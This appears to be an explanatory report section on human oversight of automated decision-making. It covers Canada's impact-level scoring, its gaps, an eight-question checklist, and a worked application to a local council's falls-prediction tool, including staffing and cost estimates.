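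| Level | Score | Typical effects | Human role | Outside experts | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Brief and reversible | None required in each decision | None | None required |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | None required in each decision | At least one | None required |
| III | 51–75% | Lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | At least one | The department's deputy head |
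| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible | A person makes the final decision | At least two | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Some of these requirements may have changed in 2025. In *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Government of Canada proposed keeping the division between Levels II and III. But it also proposed that people check quality and be able to override the system at the lower levels, and that a senior official approve every system. The government's *Progress on AI in government* confirms that the final amendment strengthened senior accountability, testing and monitoring. The current assessment page, dated May 2026, still ties the extent of human involvement to the level.

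For example, a system with 95 risk points scores 56% and falls in Level III. If the department earns the deduction, the score drops to 48%, which moves the system to Level II, where a person no longer has to make each final decision. The department has in effect replaced case-by-case review with consultation, data checks and a better appeals process. This could be a good exchange for a falls tool, since reading flagged people's notes would have increased the number of people missed. But it is harder to defend letting one point out of 77 determine whether a person must make each final decision.

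### Strengths and gaps in the Canadian approach

The assessment's timing is a clear strength. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish it. They must also update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The English council did not do its assessment at the start of the design phase.

Adding a nominal reviewer also does not exempt a system from the directive. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it shows an official a score or makes one decision in a series, even if the official makes the final decision. Pilots are also in scope when they affect real people. A program that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, is out of scope. In the UK, by contrast, a firm can avoid the safeguards for solely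 automated decisions if a human reviewer is meaningfully involved, which gives it a reason to claim such involvement.

One weakness of the scoring is that it adds up the points, so low scores in other areas can hide a serious risk in one. A system with all 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score 31%, which is Level II. A system with the maximum score in every area except data would score 67%, too low for Level IV. Real systems rarely score so unevenly, but it would be safer to let a very severe impact set a minimum level.

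Departments are also told to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the true one. Suppose the team whose system should score 95 can't answer five questions that should have added three points each. Its score drops to 80, or 47%, and the system moves from Level III to Level II only because the team didn't know the answers. Giving unknown answers the highest score until someone finds the true ones would give teams a reason to look for them.

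Requiring a person to make the "final decision" directs attention to the last step. The falls programme arguably meets that requirement because the caller chooses the service, although nobody looks at the people with low scores. An organisation therefore needs to map the decision points before it uses a score to decide where people belong.

### Eight questions in order

The list below combines parts of these frameworks with questions from the falls, insurance, weapons and aviation cases. The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

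| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. What problem needs solving, and could the organisation solve it without prediction? | *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*; the test against a simple rule is a synthesis |
| 2. Where are the decision points? | The same paper, building on Binns and Veale |
| 3. Whom does each one affect, including people the system does not flag? | Government of Canada for effects on clients; the attention to unflagged people is a synthesis from the falls case |
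| 4. Which errors can happen, and who can see them? | The first half is standard in risk assessment; the second is a synthesis |
| 5. How fast does the system act, and can anyone undo the result? | Government of Canada for reversibility; speed is a synthesis from weapons and aviation |
| 6. Which human role fits? | The second and third of the four questions, and Canada's levels |
| 7. Does that person have the authority, information, time and skill? | EDPS, and the last of the four questions |
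| 8. What will the organisation measure, and what result would make it stop? | EDPS for measurement; fixing the result in advance is a synthesis |

No one has tested whether organisations that work through this combined list make better decisions. The support for it comes from cases where someone left out a question and people came to harm or missed out on help, which is weaker evidence than a trial.

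### Whether to predict at all

It helps to describe the problem without mentioning the tool. "We need to find people at high risk of falling" already implies that the solution is a prediction. If the problem is described as "older people get help only after they have broken a hip", the solution could also be a telephone line, a routine question about past falls or a letter to everyone over 80.

*Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* warns against using automation as a patch. Boeing used software to deal with the effects of larger engines, and carmakers use driver monitoring because their cars can't yet drive themselves safely. Both patches left people with a supervising job they could not do reliably. A council that buys a prediction tool because it is short of care staff should check that it will have enough staff to respond to the predictions.

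A council can compare a tool with a simple rule before it phones anyone. It asks the supplier to score notes from a past year that the model was not trained on, and lists the 500 people with the highest scores. It then makes a second list of 500 people using a rule based on, for example, age and previous falls, and checks hospital and ambulance records to count how many people on each list fell in the following months. These records miss minor falls, but this affects both lists. If the rule does as well as the tool, the council can skip the remaining questions.

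### Decision points and the people who see the errors

A team can find the decision points by following two imaginary people through the process, one who gets the most attention and one who gets the least. Every step where their treatment differs is a decision point. In the falls programme, the second person is easy to forget because she leaves the process as soon as she gets a low score.

For each step, the team then asks who would notice a mistake and whether that person has any reason to report it. An insurer can easily see that a patient stayed in a nursing facility longer than the software estimated. If a patient goes home too early, the harm happens elsewhere, and her family may be the only people who know the cause. An organisation that learns only from the errors it can see will keep correcting those, while the errors it misses may get worse.

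A correct prediction can still cause harm, for example by frightening an older woman so much that she stops going out. Whoever calls her about the prediction therefore needs to know how to talk about risk. BS 8611, a British standard for the ethical design of robots, extends risk assessment from physical injury to psychological and social harm.

### Speed and whether anyone can undo the result

A person can act as a backup only if she can notice a problem, understand it and respond in the time available. United Nations rules for some highly automated cars give drivers ten seconds to take over before the car makes an emergency manoeuvre. Many experts told the UK's Law Commission that ten seconds was too short. How long a driver needs depends on how attentive she was and how complicated the road is, so a fixed limit will be too short for some drivers.

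An organisation should time ordinary users under realistic conditions. If many of them need longer than the system allows, training alone is unlikely to make them fast enough, and the designers need to change the system.

Speed is not a problem for the falls programme, but reversibility is harder to judge, because a decision that is easy to reverse can still have results that can't be undone. If the council misses someone this month, it can phone her next month, but she may have had a fracture in between.

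### Matching the role to the error

Case-by-case review suits errors that a person can recognise in a single case, if the reviewer has time and information the system lacks. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County had both when they read family records. If an error, such as a threshold that is too high, shows up only across many cases, the organisation needs to oversee the system as a whole. If the system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people have to set its limits beforehand. If the choice is about someone's own life, such as whether to join an exercise class, that person should make it.

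Regulators sometimes focus on real-time oversight because it is the last chance to intervene before an output takes effect (EDPS, 2025). That makes sense for a system that can injure someone within seconds, but it matters less in the falls programme, where the choices that affect the most people come earlier.

The same paper defines oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. The British legal test requires only that the reviewer really took part, so a reviewer could pass it and still make the decisions worse. An organisation has to meet the legal test, but it should use the stricter definition to decide whether the reviewer's job is worth creating.

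### Giving the person what the job needs

The EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that operators have the authority to decide or suitable means to override the system. Its 2026 checklist turns these conditions into arrangements that an auditor can verify. The operator's job description authorizes her to override the system. Each shift has a maximum workload, and she has no other tasks while overseeing the system. If she suspects a wider fault, she can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. For decisions with legal or other serious effects, at least two people review the case independently.

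A reviewer who needs 15 minutes for each case can handle at most 28 in a seven-hour day. If the system produces 100 cases a day, the organisation needs four reviewers or a different role for people.

The checklist also recommends testing staff on decisions without the system and, where doing so can't harm anyone, adding deliberate errors to see whether staff notice them. The first test would show whether staff hired after the system was introduced can manage without it.

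One of its principles is not to launch a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. This is right for software that acts by itself, like MCAS. But a child-protection score leaves out what the caller has just reported, so workers ought to disagree with it fairly often. The principle should apply when people have to correct a system's mistakes, not when they add information the system was never meant to have.

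Reviewers can cause errors as well as catch them, and the ICO's *Human review* warns that their mistakes can affect a system's later decisions. If a practitioner wrongly removes isolated people from a falls list and the supplier retrains the model on her choices, the model may stop flagging such people. The ICO expects organisations to test the review process on a sample and to log what reviewers decide and why. These logs would help the supplier tell useful corrections from mistakes.

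### What to measure and when to stop

Sampling works best when it includes people who received nothing. EDPS recommends auditing a set share of decisions, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. A fixed share can make the sample too large or too small, because the precision of an estimate depends mostly on the number of cases sampled. Ten per cent of Norfolk's 106,000 residents with case notes would be 10,600 people, whose notes would take 2,650 hours to read. For a council with 1,500 service users, it would be 150 people, which may be too few. A random sample of about 300 would give both councils a similar margin of error.

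Complaints and overrides are useful too, as long as someone acts on them. The 2024 Canadian proposal would have departments record both, along with unexpected effects, and use them to find and correct problems. But these records contain little about people who don't know a system scored them.

Before the launch, an organisation should write down what would make it stop using the system. Once managers have spent money and made public promises, they may find it easier to explain away a bad result. A council could decide, for example, to drop its tool for predicting falls if a simple rule finds as many of the people who fall, and to suspend it the same day it discovers that the software has been calculating scores from missing data.

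Someone also has to be willing to report the bad result. Sullenberger told Congress that protection for whistle-blowers must be strong and effective, and the falls researchers repeat his advice. A council should also keep its simple rule ready, because it is easier to stop using a tool when there is a fallback. If the tool fails, callers can work from the rule's list the next morning.

### The list applied to a falls tool

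The table applies questions 2 to 8 to a falls tool like the council's. The roles and checks are suggestions, and the council in the study did not use most of them.

| Decision point | Likely error | Who can see it | Human role | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to predict | The tool finds people whom staff write about often | Care staff and residents, if someone asks them | Managers decide with care staff and residents during design | Compare scores with hospital and ambulance records |
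| Extracting risks from notes | "Not at risk of a fall" counts as a risk | The supplier, or a council with the right to test | Council and supplier approve each new version | Run invented notes with known answers |
| Deciding who is eligible | People without case notes get no score | Community groups and GPs | Managers set the entry rules and open another route | Compare the people reached with the local population |
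| Setting the threshold | People who will fall get no call | Nobody in the process | A named manager sets it and can change it | Follow up 300 unflagged people after the period ends |
| Removing names from the list | An old record shows that someone lives in a care home | Nobody, unless the person complains | An administrator checks each name | A second person rechecks some removals |
| Choosing a service | The offer doesn't suit the person | The resident and the caller | They decide together | Ask later whether the service arrived and helped |
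| Continuing the programme | The calls prevent few falls | Nobody, without a comparison group | A senior officer can end it | Phone people in random order and compare those still waiting |

The errors that nobody can see occur at the threshold, in the removals and in the decision to continue. A council with limited staff time should start with these three, because callers and residents will notice many of the other problems.

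The removals also show that a small clerical step can need more attention than it gets. Excluding care home residents also excludes a woman who has moved back home if her record is out of date, so she will never get a call. Rechecking 50 removals would take a few hours and show whether this happens often.

### Where two councils could reasonably differ

Suppose two councils use the Canadian questionnaire to score the same falls tool. Both give it 66 points outside the impact area, largely because it uses health information from free-text notes. The first council gives it 18 points for impact because a person who gets no call keeps all her existing care. The total is 84 points, just under 50%, which is Level II. The second council gives it 24 points for impact because some people never recover from a broken hip. That brings the total to 90 points, or 53%, which is Level III.

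Six points determine whether a person has to make each final decision. If the second council required a person to decide whom it phones, staff would also have to consider the people with low scores, which would take about 2,500 hours for 10,000 people. Both scores are defensible. The disagreement is about whether to judge the tool by what it takes away from people or by what it could have prevented, and better data on the tool's accuracy would not settle it.

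Councils could also disagree about a tool that is only slightly better than a rule. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people will fall, and for the same number of calls the tool finds 195 of them and the rule finds 180. One council might buy the tool to reach the extra 15 people, though only about three of them would accept a referral if acceptance is as low as in the first phase of Norfolk's programme. Another might prefer a rule that staff can explain in a sentence and that needs no supplier. The rule seems better unless the tool is cheap, but a council with strong evidence that its services prevent fractures could reasonably choose the tool.

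A difference between councils is not reasonable if it arises because one of them never asked the relevant question. For example, a council that has never estimated how many people its tool misses can't claim to have given those people a different weight than its neighbour did.

### What a small council could afford

A small council may have the least need for a prediction tool. The councils in the table are invented. As before, the tool flags 35% of service users, and each call takes 20 minutes.

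| | 1,500 service users | 10,000 service users |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to phone everyone | 500 | 3,333 |
| Hours to phone the people the tool flags | 175 | 1,167 |
| Hours the tool saves | 325 | 2,167 |
| Value of those hours at £20 each | £6,500 | £43,333 |

The smaller council could phone every service user once a year using about a third of one full-time worker's hours. The tool would save money on calls only if its licence, data protection work and any sampling together cost less than £6,500 a year. Phoning everyone would produce more referrals, so the council might need more exercise classes. But nobody would miss a call because of a low score, and the council would not have to defend a threshold. People unknown to social care would still need another way to be referred.

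If a small council wants a tool, the cheapest protections are in the contract. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it, and to let outside reviewers do so, for purposes such as audits and investigations. A council could ask for the same right, and for all the low scores, before it signs, because it will have much less bargaining power afterwards.

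Following up 300 unflagged people would be more work. If each phone call takes 20 minutes, the calls would take 100 hours, nearly a third of the time the tool saves the smaller council. Several councils with the same supplier could split the sample, though a combined result might hide a problem in one area.

Councils would also need to pool their results to compare the tool with a rule. If 60% of the people on the tool's list fall and 50% of those on the rule's list do, the difference is 10 percentage points. A council with 100 people on each list couldn't reliably detect that difference, because its margin of error would be about 14 points. Five such councils would have 500 people on each list and a margin of about six points, which is small enough.

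Outside review need not be expensive either. Canada accepts university staff and researchers from non-governmental organisations as reviewers, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends consulting people from affected groups where possible. A few councils could share one academic reviewer and ask a local older people's group to join the review. Its members might not know how to test a classifier, but they could explain why someone would hide a fall from her care worker.
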